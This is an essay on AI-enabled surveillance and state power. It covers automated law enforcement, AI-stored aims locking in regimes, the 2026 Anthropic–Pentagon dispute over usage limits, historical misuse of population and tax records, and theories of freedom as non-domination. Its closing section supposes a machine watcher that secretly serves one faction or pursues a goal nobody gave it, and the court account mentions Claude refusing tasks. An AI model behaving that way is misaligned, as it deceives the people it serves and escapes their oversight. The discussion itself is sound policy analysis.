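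Somebody would also have to repair the servers and keep the electricity on, so a strike like Berlin's would remain possible, but it would involve fewer people, whom a ruler could pay well and watch closely. In 1920 the central bank's staff rejected orders that lacked valid authorisation, and engineers could build a machine to do the same. Whether anyone should rely on a machine's own judgement about orders is a separate question.

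### Full enforcement and changing the law

Officers also decide when to leave people alone. A policeman who sees a student smoking cannabis may walk on because he is busy or thinks the law is silly. In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney argue that societies need this leniency to change. They expect AI systems to detect every breach, from shoplifting to jaywalking, and to fine people on the spot.

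Schneier and Penney's examples are same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana. Both were once illegal, and most people thought they were immoral. Public opinion changed first, and the law changed later. Schneier and Penney think the change in opinion depended on a counterculture of people who broke the law and showed others that little harm came of it. If surveillance deters or punishes all of them, the public never sees that evidence and has no reason to change its mind, and social progress, they write, becomes impossible.

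An obvious objection is that bad laws survive because police seldom enforce them, so the people with enough influence to change them rarely suffer from them. US President Ulysses S. Grant said in his 1869 inaugural address that he knew no better way to get a bad law repealed than to enforce it strictly.

How likely voters are to change a fully enforced law depends on who breaks it. Take a town of 1,000 voters, of whom 600 sometimes drive slightly too fast and 30 are gay. If a machine fines every speeding driver, a majority has a reason to vote for a higher limit. If it also punishes every same-sex relationship, the 30 gay voters suffer but can't outvote the other 970. They have to persuade them, which is very hard if no gay person dares to live openly.

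Many drivers in Houston resented the cameras that automatically fined people for running red lights, and in 2010 the city's voters had the cameras switched off. Running a red light remained illegal, which suggests that when a law is strictly enforced, people may object to the machine enforcing it before they object to the law itself.

Laws against gay sex are a harder test for Grant's view, because strict enforcement twice brought them before the Supreme Court. Police in Atlanta arrested Michael Hardwick in his bedroom in 1982, and in 1986 the Court upheld Georgia's law by 5 votes to 4. Police near Houston arrested John Lawrence and Tyron Garner in 1998, and in 2003 the Court struck down Texas's law by 6 votes to 3. Between the two decisions, many more Americans had come to know openly gay people, opinion had shifted, and about half of the states with such laws had dropped them. The Court's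 membership had also changed, so the two cases aren't fully comparable. Still, an arrest led to reform only after years in which many people had broken the law without being arrested.

But "impossible" is too strong. France stopped punishing sodomy in 1791, when legislators left it out of a new penal code, without any visible movement of people breaking the law. Reformers can also point to other countries where an act is legal. A democracy with full enforcement would probably still repeal laws that annoy most voters, perhaps faster than now, but would be slower to repeal laws that hurt an unpopular few. Grant's remedy requires the people who make the laws to feel their effects. A dictatorship's rulers don't answer to voters, and they could program the system to ignore themselves and their friends.

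### Could a regime last forever?

If officials can't refuse and breaches can't spread, a bad government might last a very long time. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examined why the worst regimes of the twentieth century ended or became milder. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and China relaxed after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors didn't want to rule in the same way. Free countries abroad also gave people something to compare their own lives with. Caplan therefore worried most about a world government with no rivals, and about technologies that could solve the problem of succession, for example by prolonging a leader's life or screening people for loyalty. His estimate, which he admitted was guesswork, was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand.

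In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that a regime could store its founders' aims in AI systems and have those systems run its institutions indefinitely. Human successors drift from a founder's aims. If each new leader has an 80 per cent chance of keeping the founder's course, the chance that five in a row do so is about 33 per cent. A regime using AI can limit drift by keeping several digital copies of its instructions and using them to correct one another. If it keeps three copies, each with a 1 per cent chance of corruption in a year, and every year restores them to whatever two of the three agree on, the chance that two or more go wrong in the same year is about 0.03 per cent. More copies would reduce that chance further.

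Although that arithmetic protects the text of the instructions, it doesn't settle what they mean in a situation the founders never imagined. A regime that can't change its aims may also cope badly with surprises.

The ways past rulers have lost power give some idea of what such a regime would have to prevent. *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), by the political scientist Milan Svolik, counts 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008.

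| How the leader fell | Number | Example | What surveillance and automated enforcement could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | Portugal, 1974 | Plotters are easier to find, and soldiers matter less |
| Popular uprising | 32 | Romania, 1989 | Police detain organisers early, and machines don't change sides as Romania's army did |
| Public pressure for democracy | 30 | Benin, 1990–91 | The ruler has less need to bargain |
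| Assassination | 20 | South Korea, 1979 | Outsiders find it harder, but insiders may not |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | Uganda, 1979 | Little, unless AI also strengthens the army |

The count covers leaders rather than regimes, and a coup often replaces one dictator with another. Still, insiders removed more than two thirds of these leaders, and crowds removed only about a tenth. A surveillance system that suppressed every protest would leave a dictator exposed to insiders, the most common threat, unless it also watched the elite.

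Watching the elite is difficult because some of its members run the surveillance. In 1979, the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot and killed President Park Chung-hee at a dinner. Lavrentiy Beria controlled the Soviet secret police after Stalin's death, but within four months his colleagues had secretly agreed to arrest him. AI might let a ruler rely on fewer insiders, but each of those left would have more power. A ruler could avoid this only by trusting the machine more than any person, and who commands it would have to be settled again at every succession.

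Foreign pressure can also still constrain a regime. Tanzania's army drove Idi Amin out of Uganda, and his secret police's knowledge of Ugandans did not prevent it. A regime that depends on AI also needs advanced chips, which few countries can make, and Amodei wants democracies to stop selling them to China for this reason. But he also thinks the world could split into several autocratic blocs, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with none able to conquer the others and each secure against its own people. Rivalry between states would then limit how far a regime could expand but do little for its subjects.

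Economic failure brings down authoritarian governments less reliably than people often assume. It helped to bring down Benin's military ruler, Mathieu Kérékou, who agreed to a national conference after the state ran out of money for salaries and its employees went on strike. It also weakened the Soviet Union. But North Korea's regime survived a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people, and its ruling family has passed power from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011. The regime relied on informers and prison camps, before AI could have made much difference. In Benin, unpaid officials could stop the state from working, and automation would remove that kind of pressure.

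Surveillance could close off some of the ways dictatorships end, so that one that would have lasted 40 years lasts 80. The evidence fits this fear better than the forecast of a thousand-year dictatorship, which none of it supports. No modern totalitarian state has lasted 100 years, and claims about much longer periods depend on what future machines might do.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

If machines take over work that officers could refuse to do, the companies that make the machines may be the ones left who can refuse. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over whether companies should be able to.

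The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. That September it demanded access to the model for "all lawful uses", according to the company's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted the same terms from four leading AI developers.

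On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. The company refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from the appeals court's opinion.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal" (ClickOrlando, *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways*, 2026). He also said the Pentagon would not let any company "dictate the terms" of its operational decisions (Salcedo, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*, 2026). If such surveillance is illegal and the Pentagon doesn't want it, a contract that forbids it and one that permits all lawful uses both look harmless. The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about who decides in doubtful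 cases.

Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions, and he supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. But in *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, he said that using AI for mass domestic surveillance could undermine democratic values. In an essay the month before, he explained why he did not think existing law was enough. He wrote that it would probably be constitutional for the American government to record every conversation people hold in public. Nobody could have sorted through so many recordings before, but AI could use them to infer most citizens' loyalties. Purchased phone data raises the same problem.

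In early March, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days, and contractors could no longer use them in their work for the department. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the government had normally kept this label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, and that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had failed.

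Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the first. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government, which violated its right to free speech. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but not to turn a contract dispute into a wider punishment.

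On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The two courts differed partly because the laws before them are worded differently. Judge Lin's case involved a law on the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, while the law before the appeals court covers manipulation by "any person". According to Mondaq, the majority held that a supplier needs no hostile intent, and that ordinary training and safety restrictions can count as manipulation if they might deny the government a function it needs. The majority saw no link between the designation and Anthropic's public advocacy. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that a supplier that is open about its limits and sticks to them doesn't pose the sort of danger the law was meant for, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic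 as supply chain risk*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance. By 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, only one of the two designations stands.

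### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut a budget, and courts can stop an unlawful programme, but none of them chose Amodei. People who approve of this refusal may dislike the next one. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, so one businessman's judgement limited what an army at war could do.

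The military also needs equipment that works when it is wanted. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a far broader restriction than the two limits the company describes. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the model after delivery. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court thought it enough that the company trained the model and could offer updates. The court also cited times when Claude had refused tasks, though the firm adds that Anthropic later resolved those problems.

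On the other side, a supplier that states its limits in advance doesn't take control from the customer, who can buy elsewhere, as Judge Lin's ruling allows. The government's own lawyers also decide, at first, what counts as "lawful". The NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years under a secret interpretation of a statute, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it. Until that ruling, a contractor bound to permit all lawful uses would have had no grounds to object, while one with a clause against mass surveillance could have objected if it had been told about the collection.

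Anthropic also has interests of its own. The Decoder reports that critics accuse it of stoking fears to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps the American immigration service track migrants. A later chief executive could drop the restriction, or shareholders could press the company to do so.

The punishment matters more than the lost contract. A company that gives up one customer on principle loses a known amount of revenue. If refusing can also get its products banned from the work of every defence contractor, it stands to lose much more, and fewer companies will refuse. The outcome of the appeal therefore matters even to people who think the Pentagon should be free to buy whatever model it likes.

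Even without the punishment, one supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. A government can also run a model with published weights on its own computers without any company's permission. Anthropic is in much the same position as General Xu, whose superiors could call on other commanders. Kapp, by contrast, could not replace the central bank or the 12 million workers who refused to cooperate with him.

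## What becomes of surveillance power held in reserve

Surveillance systems often outlast the people who built them and the reasons those people gave for building them. A supplier that trusts today's government cannot choose who will govern in ten years. Repurposing means using a system or its data for something other than its original purpose. It can happen because the owner adopts new aims, someone else takes over the system, or an outsider breaks in. A promise from the current owner does not protect against a conqueror or a hacker, and the owner may also break it.

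### The Dutch population register

Dutch towns had kept population registers since 1850, and from 1938 they kept a separate card for each resident. People had to report any change of address or marital status. The cards also showed who belonged to a Jewish congregation.

Germany occupied the Netherlands in May 1940, and its officials soon wanted a list naming every Jew. According to Tammes (2009) in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden*, they first planned to compile it from the registers. Lentz, the Dutch civil servant who supervised the registers, advised against this. The Nazis defined Jews by their grandparents, which the register cards didn't show, and tracing everyone's descent through older records would have taken years. So in January 1941 the occupiers ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to come forward within a month. Very few stayed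 away. Many assumed that officials could find the information anyway, or that neighbours and colleagues already knew.

Lentz wrote the instructions, had his staff check the forms and hired a punch-card machine to count them. The count for October 1941 was 140,001 people whom the Nazis classed as full Jews and 20,885 as half or quarter Jewish. Clerks put a clip on the register card of each full Jew and went on recording changes of address, as they always had. In 1942 the towns sent up-to-date lists to the office in charge of deportations. Most Jews then received a summons at their registered address, or police fetched them from there. The Nazis killed about 73 per cent of the Jews in the Netherlands, compared with about 40 per cent in Belgium and 25 per cent in France.

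Historians disagree about how much the registration contributed to this. Loe de Jong, who wrote the standard Dutch history of the war, called it one of the most fatal of the anti-Jewish measures, and Peter Romijn called it an indispensable first step. Tammes tested the idea by comparing 21 countries and territories. Denmark had no registration, and more than 90 per cent of its Jews survived. But in three other places without registration, at least 90 per cent died, because the killing squads in eastern Europe could rely on local police and residents to identify Jews. Tammes then compared Dutch towns. All of them carried out the registration without sabotage, yet survival rates varied enormously. They were highest in Zeeland, the first province where officials started making lists. Tammes concludes that registration by itself had no significant effect.

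The comparison of towns can't support that conclusion. Every town registered its Jews, so registration cannot explain why more Jews died in some towns than in others, but it could have raised the number of deaths in all of them. The comparison of countries is better because it includes places with no list, but it mixes two ways of killing. Officials needed addresses to summon people by post and deport them by train, whereas men who shot people just outside the victims' own village needed a guide to find them.

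Tammes also gives an example of the records contributing to deaths. In 1941, a total of 18,886 Jews stated that they were married to non-Jews, and the Germans later exempted such couples from deportation. Lentz's office thought the figure was too high, so the occupiers made these people declare their marriages again, and only about 9,500 did so successfully. Tammes writes that without the earlier count, thousands more might have been eligible for exemption. The Nazis could commit genocide without a register, but the register probably helped them in the Netherlands.

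British aircraft bombed Lentz's headquarters in April 1944 and destroyed most of the original forms. By then the Germans had deported most of the country's Jews.

The occupiers asked Jews to identify themselves because searching old records by hand was too slow. Software that can read handwriting and link family records would remove that obstacle.

### The American census

The United States used its census against some of its own residents without a change of regime. A 1929 law had promised that officials would use census answers only for statistics, and never in a way that harmed the person who gave them. In *Discussion*, Anderson and Seltzer trace how the government abandoned this promise.

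In late 1939 the Justice Department and military intelligence agencies proposed opening individual census returns to the FBI. The census director, William Austin, objected, and the administration dropped the idea early in 1940. The proposal would have discouraged people from answering that year's census, and an election was coming. Austin had to retire a year later. His successor, J. C. Capt, began working for the change within days of his appointment and kept trying after two attempts failed. In March 1942, three months after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Congress made the change in the Second War Powers Act.

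The Census Bureau had counted people of "Japanese race" block by block in the 1940 census. The tables contained no names, but they showed the army which streets to go to. The army removed about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast and held them in camps. The War Department's report, quoted in *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*, called the 1940 census the most important single source of information before the removals.

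The bureau also handed over names at least once. In August 1943, while investigating reported threats to the president, the Secret Service asked for a list of Japanese Americans in Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). It received information on 79 people within seven days. William Seltzer took this speed as a sign of a well-established procedure, but HeraldNet reports that the researchers found no evidence of similar releases elsewhere. The wartime power expired in 1947.

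According to Fordham University, Seltzer and Anderson concluded that the bureau broke no law by releasing the names, because Congress had already changed the law. The legal promise of confidentiality had lasted 13 years, until the first emergency that tested it.

The block tables also show why removing names may not be enough. Anderson and Seltzer call such tables "meso data", totals for areas small enough for someone to target a group. In 2003 the Census Bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security similar tables of Arab Americans by postal code. The department said it wanted them to choose languages for airport signs, an explanation Anderson and Seltzer consider absurd.

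The agency that asks for access may not be the one that misuses it. In 1939, the FBI pushed for access to census records. In 1942, the army went ahead with a mass evacuation even though the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, argued that nobody had made the security case for it.

### COINTELPRO and Church's warning

J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI from 1924 until he died in 1972, so its targets changed during that time without a conquest or a new director. In 1956 the bureau started a secret programme called COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", to disrupt the American Communist Party. It later extended the programme to the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan, Black political organisations and the student left. Agents used what they learned from informers and wiretaps to get people sacked, break up marriages and turn groups against each other.

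The FBI's treatment of Martin Luther King also went from suspicion of communism to political harassment. In 1963 Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved wiretaps on King because the FBI suspected one of his advisers of working for the Communists. The FBI then bugged King's hotel rooms and offered journalists stories about his sex life. In 1964 it mailed him a tape with an anonymous letter, which he took as a suggestion that he kill himself.

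Hoover closed COINTELPRO in April 1971 because activists had burgled a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, the month before and sent the stolen files to newspapers. A Senate committee led by Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976 and found that FBI headquarters had approved 2,370 COINTELPRO actions. It also found that the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax office, had opened files for political reasons on more than 11,000 people and groups between 1969 and 1973.

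Senator Frank Church's best-known warning was about surveillance technology that the government had mostly used on foreign targets. In a television interview in August 1975, he said that the United States needed the ability to intercept messages to watch its enemies. But he warned that a government could turn the same equipment on Americans at any time, and then "there would be no place to hide". If a dictator ever took over, he said, the equipment could make tyranny total.

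Half a century later, that tyranny has not arrived, though part of the warning came true with the NSA's telephone-records programme. But a government doesn't need total surveillance to ruin the lives of people it has singled out. COINTELPRO did its damage mostly with informers, letters and a few wiretaps.

### Tax records and deportation

In 1976 Congress tightened privacy law for tax returns after Richard Nixon's White House had tried to use the IRS against its opponents. The Congressional Hispanic Caucus (2026) led a brief, signed by 115 members of Congress, that drew on this history in a case about a new use of tax records.

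Immigrants who are in the United States illegally still owe tax, and many file returns that show where they live. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) wanted those addresses, and in 2025 it signed an agreement with the IRS under a legal exception that lets investigators of non-tax crimes request certain information. *The IRS Is Building a Vast System to Share Millions of Taxpayers' Data with ICE* (Asher-Schapiro, 2025) reports that the IRS's top lawyer, Andrew De Mello, refused a request for more than seven million addresses because he thought it unlawful. He lost his post two days later. The IRS went ahead under existing law, without the kind of new statute that Austin's successor had needed in 1941 to get around the law.

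That summer ICE asked for the addresses of 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied 47,289. The statute requires the investigating agency to provide the person's address with each request, presumably so that it can't simply submit a list of names. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), the IRS software bypassed this requirement in about 90 per cent of the disclosures by matching names and taxpayer numbers and accepting any five- or nine-digit number in the address field as a postal code. Some of ICE's entries read "Unknown Address". In February 2026, a judge found that the IRS had broken the law approximately 42,695 times (Fortune, 2026).

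The law also limits disclosure to officials who are "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation, but ICE named one employee as the contact for all 1.28 million people. Spending one minute on each person would take that employee more than ten years of full-time work.

The government has a reasonable argument for some sharing. The exception covers addresses, and officials want to find people whom courts have already ordered to leave. In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the agreement was probably lawful as written. But FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026) reports that on 8 September the same court upheld an order blocking the way the IRS had carried out the agreement, which the court said "indisputably contravenes" the tax code. MundoNow's *Federal Appeals Court Blocks IRS Data Sharing With ICE* (2026)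 notes that ICE can still make individual requests that meet the legal conditions.

A separate order from a court in Massachusetts forbids ICE to use the addresses it already has. The government has appealed. *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* (Manganis, 2026) reports that the judges at the 7 October hearing repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the law could expose almost anyone's tax return. They have not yet ruled.

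The safeguards have therefore worked in part. Courts stopped the transfers, but only after tens of thousands of addresses had left the IRS. It is even clearer with Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, that copied data is hard to recover. *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reported from court filings that Medicaid officials improperly gave ICE data on millions of people, and that ICE passed it to Palantir. In September a California judge was still trying to settle who was covered by his order limiting the use of Medicaid data, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*.

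In December, the IRS added a question about citizenship to the main individual tax return for the first time (Lucero, 2026, *IRS Adds Citizenship Query To Form 1040 Despite Pushback*). The answers could make a later request from ICE much easier to fill.

Statements about future plans have been no more durable than the rules on tax returns. In May 2024 the IRS told federal auditors that its criminal investigators had no plans to use facial recognition from outside the government. In March 2026 those investigators bought a subscription to Clearview AI, a company that sells facial recognition. Biometric Update's *IRS buys Clearview access in facial recognition reversal* also reports that IRS staff later used facial recognition in investigations connected to protests at an immigration detention centre, though the records don't establish that they used Clearview.

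### Outsiders who break in

A surveillance system can also serve people its owner never meant to help. In the early 1990s, the FBI feared that digital telephone exchanges would make wiretapping impossible. Congress therefore passed CALEA in 1994, which requires phone companies to build their networks so that police can intercept calls. Schneier recalls in *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor* that security experts warned for years that others would use the same access.

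In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had entered the networks of AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. The hackers may have spent months inside the systems that handle court-approved wiretaps, according to Nextgov's *It’s time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* (2024). The following month, American officials confirmed that the group had stolen customers' call records, copied some information related to court-ordered surveillance, and obtained the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics.

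A list of wiretaps can show a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the FBI has discovered. The United States built the wiretap system partly to catch spies, but it may have helped them avoid capture.

It is less certain how much of the theft depended on CALEA. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, says the hackers succeeded by exploiting the system the law required. But phone companies also hold call records for billing, so a thief could steal those from a network with no wiretap system. The computer scientist Matt Blaze argued more broadly to Congress that the legal requirements have hardly changed in three decades, while phone networks now consist of ordinary computers that offer intruders many more ways in (reproduced in *Arguing Against CALEA*, Schneier, 2025). He considered something like Salt Typhoon inevitable.

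Even a surveillance function that nobody uses can be dangerous. In 2004 intruders got into Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges, whose software contained a wiretapping feature the company had not bought and was not using. They switched it on and tapped about a hundred phones for months, including the prime minister's. Nobody has established for certain who they were.

### Are these only the bad cases?

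A list of disasters can make surveillance look dangerous, but it doesn't show how often population registers are repurposed, because it leaves out the harmless ones. *The Dark Side of Numbers*, by Seltzer and Anderson, studies the role of population data in human rights abuses, so it has this limit. Most registers hurt nobody in most years. Denmark and Sweden have kept detailed records of all their residents for decades and use them to pay pensions and study disease, and the Netherlands still has a population register.

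They show that it can happen in a democracy, under a law that forbids it, and within about two years of an official's firm refusal. Even a small yearly risk adds up over many years. If a register has a 1 per cent chance each year of falling into dangerous hands, the chance over 50 years is about 40 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is hypothetical, and the true figure is surely lower for Denmark than for a country with frequent coups.

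The critic can also ask how much difference the system makes to a government set on persecuting people. Such a government may manage without it, as the killing squads did in eastern Europe. The fair comparison is between what the government would do with the system and without it, and historians can rarely observe both. Tammes's study is useful for this reason, even if its conclusion is too strong.

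Judging each kind of record separately makes more sense than judging whole systems. Dutch towns could hardly have organised elections without addresses, but they didn't need to record religion. Leaving religion out might not have saved many people, though, because the Germans identified Jews mainly from their own declarations.

### Systems that governments gave up

Governments have also ended surveillance programmes, sometimes before they were finished.

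| System | How far it got | What stopped it | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total Information Awareness, US | Research and tests | Press attention, then a vote in Congress in 2003 | Some projects, at other agencies |
| Bulk telephone records, US | Years of operation | A leak, a court ruling, a new law and poor results | Other ways of getting records, including purchase |
| National Identity Register, UK | About 15,000 cards issued | The 2010 election | Nothing, after officials shredded the disks |

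Total Information Awareness was a research programme that the American Defense Department began after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its researchers wanted to find terrorists by searching for suspicious patterns in records of travel, purchases, phone calls and medical treatment. John Poindexter, who had been Ronald Reagan's national security adviser, ran the programme. A court had overturned his convictions for misleading Congress in the Iran–Contra affair. His office's logo showed an eye on top of a pyramid, looking at the globe.

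Newspapers took notice of the programme in late 2002. Congress restricted it in February 2003 and cut off the office's money that September, with support from both parties. The name, the logo and Poindexter's past had made the programme easy to attack, and no agency yet depended on it. But Congress allowed some of the work to continue for foreign intelligence, and the journalist Shane Harris reported in 2006 that several projects had moved to an office at the NSA under new names.

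The telephone-records programme was much harder to stop because it was already running and almost nobody knew about it. Congress acted only after Snowden's leak, when it replaced the programme with a narrower one. It let the legal authority for the replacement lapse in March 2020, but would probably have renewed it if the replacement had helped catch many terrorists.

Britain scrapped its National Identity Register entirely. The Labour government had planned to use it to store fingerprints and other details of most adults. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats both campaigned against it, and after forming a coalition in 2010 they repealed the law and had the disks destroyed. Few people had enrolled, so few would miss it. Scrapping the register once banks and hospitals relied on it would have been far more expensive.

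Ending each system required someone who could find out about it, object in public and win a vote. A ruler who inherits a working system and wants to misuse it has good reason to attack newspapers, courts and elections first. The successful endings are therefore reassuring about countries that stay democratic, but not about the loss of democracy that worried Church.

### Does unused power matter?

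The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom implies that a surveillance system can make the people it could harm less free, even if nobody misuses it for decades. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with their choices at will. He calls being subject to such power domination.

Pettit's central example is a slave with a kindly master. The master never beats the slave, gives no harsh orders and lets him spend his days as he likes. Pettit thinks the slave is plainly unfree, because he does as he likes only with the master's permission. He would count as free if freedom meant only that nobody interferes. But the master's mood could change tomorrow, so the slave has reason to study his moods and flatter him.

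Pettit objects to power when it dominates people, meaning that its holder can act without having to take account of their interests and opinions. A parliament that taxes people interferes with them, but it does not necessarily dominate them, because voters can remove it and courts can overrule it. This distinction helps in judging surveillance because it permits police to have the power to read messages under strict rules, but not whenever they like.

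The legal scholar Andrew Roberts argues in *A Republican Account of the Value of Privacy* (2015) that someone who secretly gathers information about a woman gains power over her, and that this is a loss of freedom whether or not she knows. Without this argument, it is hard to say how she has been harmed if the watcher never uses the information and she never changes her behaviour. The argument is weaker when the watcher can't act on the information, as with a supermarket's loyalty-card records.

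Bryce Clayton Newell, who studies surveillance law, examined police technology such as number-plate readers in a 2014 article. He argued that if the police can learn a great deal about citizens while citizens can learn little about the police, the imbalance itself is a form of domination. He therefore defends people's right to film officers and to obtain records of what the police collect. On this view, secrecy makes surveillance worse even if it keeps people from feeling afraid.

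### The case for counting only the risk

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend the older idea of freedom as non-interference, and they think Pettit has added nothing it needs. They consider how likely interference is, not only whether it happens, and ask which combinations of actions are open to a person.

Suppose a minister can read a journalist's private messages, and would leak them and get her sacked if she published an article criticising him. She can publish the article or keep her job, but not both. She is less free even if she never writes the article and he never touches her files. The slave of a kindly master is in the same position if the master would turn on him for being rude.

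Carter and Kramer can therefore explain much of what is wrong with the slave's life without a separate idea of domination. They disagree with Pettit only about a master who would not interfere whatever the slave did. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who lives in the hills above a village and is strong enough to rule it, but wants only to be left alone. Pettit's definition seems to imply that the giant dominates the villagers. Kramer finds that absurd, since they can do everything they could do if the giant didn't exist.

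Pettit objects that if only the probability of interference counts, people can make themselves freer by flattering whoever has power over them, and that this can't be right. A slave who charms his master is safer but still a slave. Carter and Kramer can reply that he has given up the option of not flattering, so he has gained less freedom than it seems. I think this answers most of the objection, but not the case of a slave who is charming by nature and gives up nothing he would ever want.

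An invented choice between two surveillance systems shows where the views lead to different decisions. Both hold everyone's messages.

| | Minister's system | Judge's system |
|---|---|---|
| Who can open a file | The minister, for any reason | Police, with a warrant that the citizen can later challenge |
| Wrongful searches per 100,000 people each year | 1 | 100 |
| Better if only the risk counts | Yes | No |
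| Better if domination counts | No | Yes |

The minister is scrupulous and hardly ever searches anyone wrongly. The police and judges are honest but overworked, and they make a hundred times as many mistakes. If all wrongful searches do equal harm, and nobody in either country is punished for criticism, Carter and Kramer should prefer the minister's system. Pettit should prefer the judges' system, because it lets people contest what the state does to them, while under the minister they depend on his good character.

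But the minister will eventually leave office. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that next year's minister will be vindictive and wrongly search a tenth of the population. The expected number of wrongful searches then rises from 1 to about 201 per 100,000 people. That is twice as many as under the judge, assuming that judges would keep the same minister in check. If the chance is above roughly 1 per cent, the minister's system is riskier, and the judge's is better on both views.

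For most real governments, the dispute makes less practical difference than it first appears. Anyone who takes the replacement of Austin or De Mello seriously will think a change of aims fairly likely, and that is reason enough to limit the power in advance. Pettit's view adds something when the risk is tiny, because it gives people a complaint that holds however well the government has behaved.

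The view that the mere ability to interfere makes people unfree also has a difficulty. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that it would make everyone always unfree, because enough of their fellow citizens could always band together and overpower them. The judges and voters who restrain the minister could do so too. Pettit can reply that a crowd that has not organised is not yet an agent with power over anyone. That distinction is fair, but it makes domination depend partly on how easily people could organise, which is close to how likely they are to do it.

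## Whether the machine itself can be trusted as the watcher

The minister, the police and the judges in that comparison are all people. A government could instead have a machine read the files and let officials open only the ones it flags. Citizens would then have to trust that the machine judges well, that it serves the people it is said to serve, and that it has no harmful aims of its own. Better data and independent checks can improve its judgement, at least for threats that aren't too rare. But a machine with excellent judgement could still work secretly for one faction or pursue a goal nobody gave it, and it would be more dangerous because its judgement was good.

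### What people do with other people's files

The best argument for using a machine as the watcher is that human watchers have abused their access. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general reported to the Senate 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused the agency's interception systems. On his first day with access, one man looked up six e-mail addresses belonging to a former girlfriend.

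Police databases have a worse record. From 2013 to 2015, database misuse led to dismissals, suspensions or resignations more than 325 times and to milder discipline more than 250 times, according to disciplinary records the Associated Press collected from American police forces and state agencies. In Minnesota, about a hundred officers from 18 agencies looked up one former policewoman's driving licence record a total of 425 times. Nobody knows the true rate of misuse, because forces find it mainly when they look for it. A Minnesota state audit concluded in 2013 that more than half of the officers who used the licence database might have searched it improperly within a single year.

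Some staff also sell information they can access. In 2022 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former manager at Twitter, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, which had given him a luxury watch and about $300,000. Prosecutors accuse a colleague, who fled to Saudi Arabia, of looking into more than 6,000 accounts.

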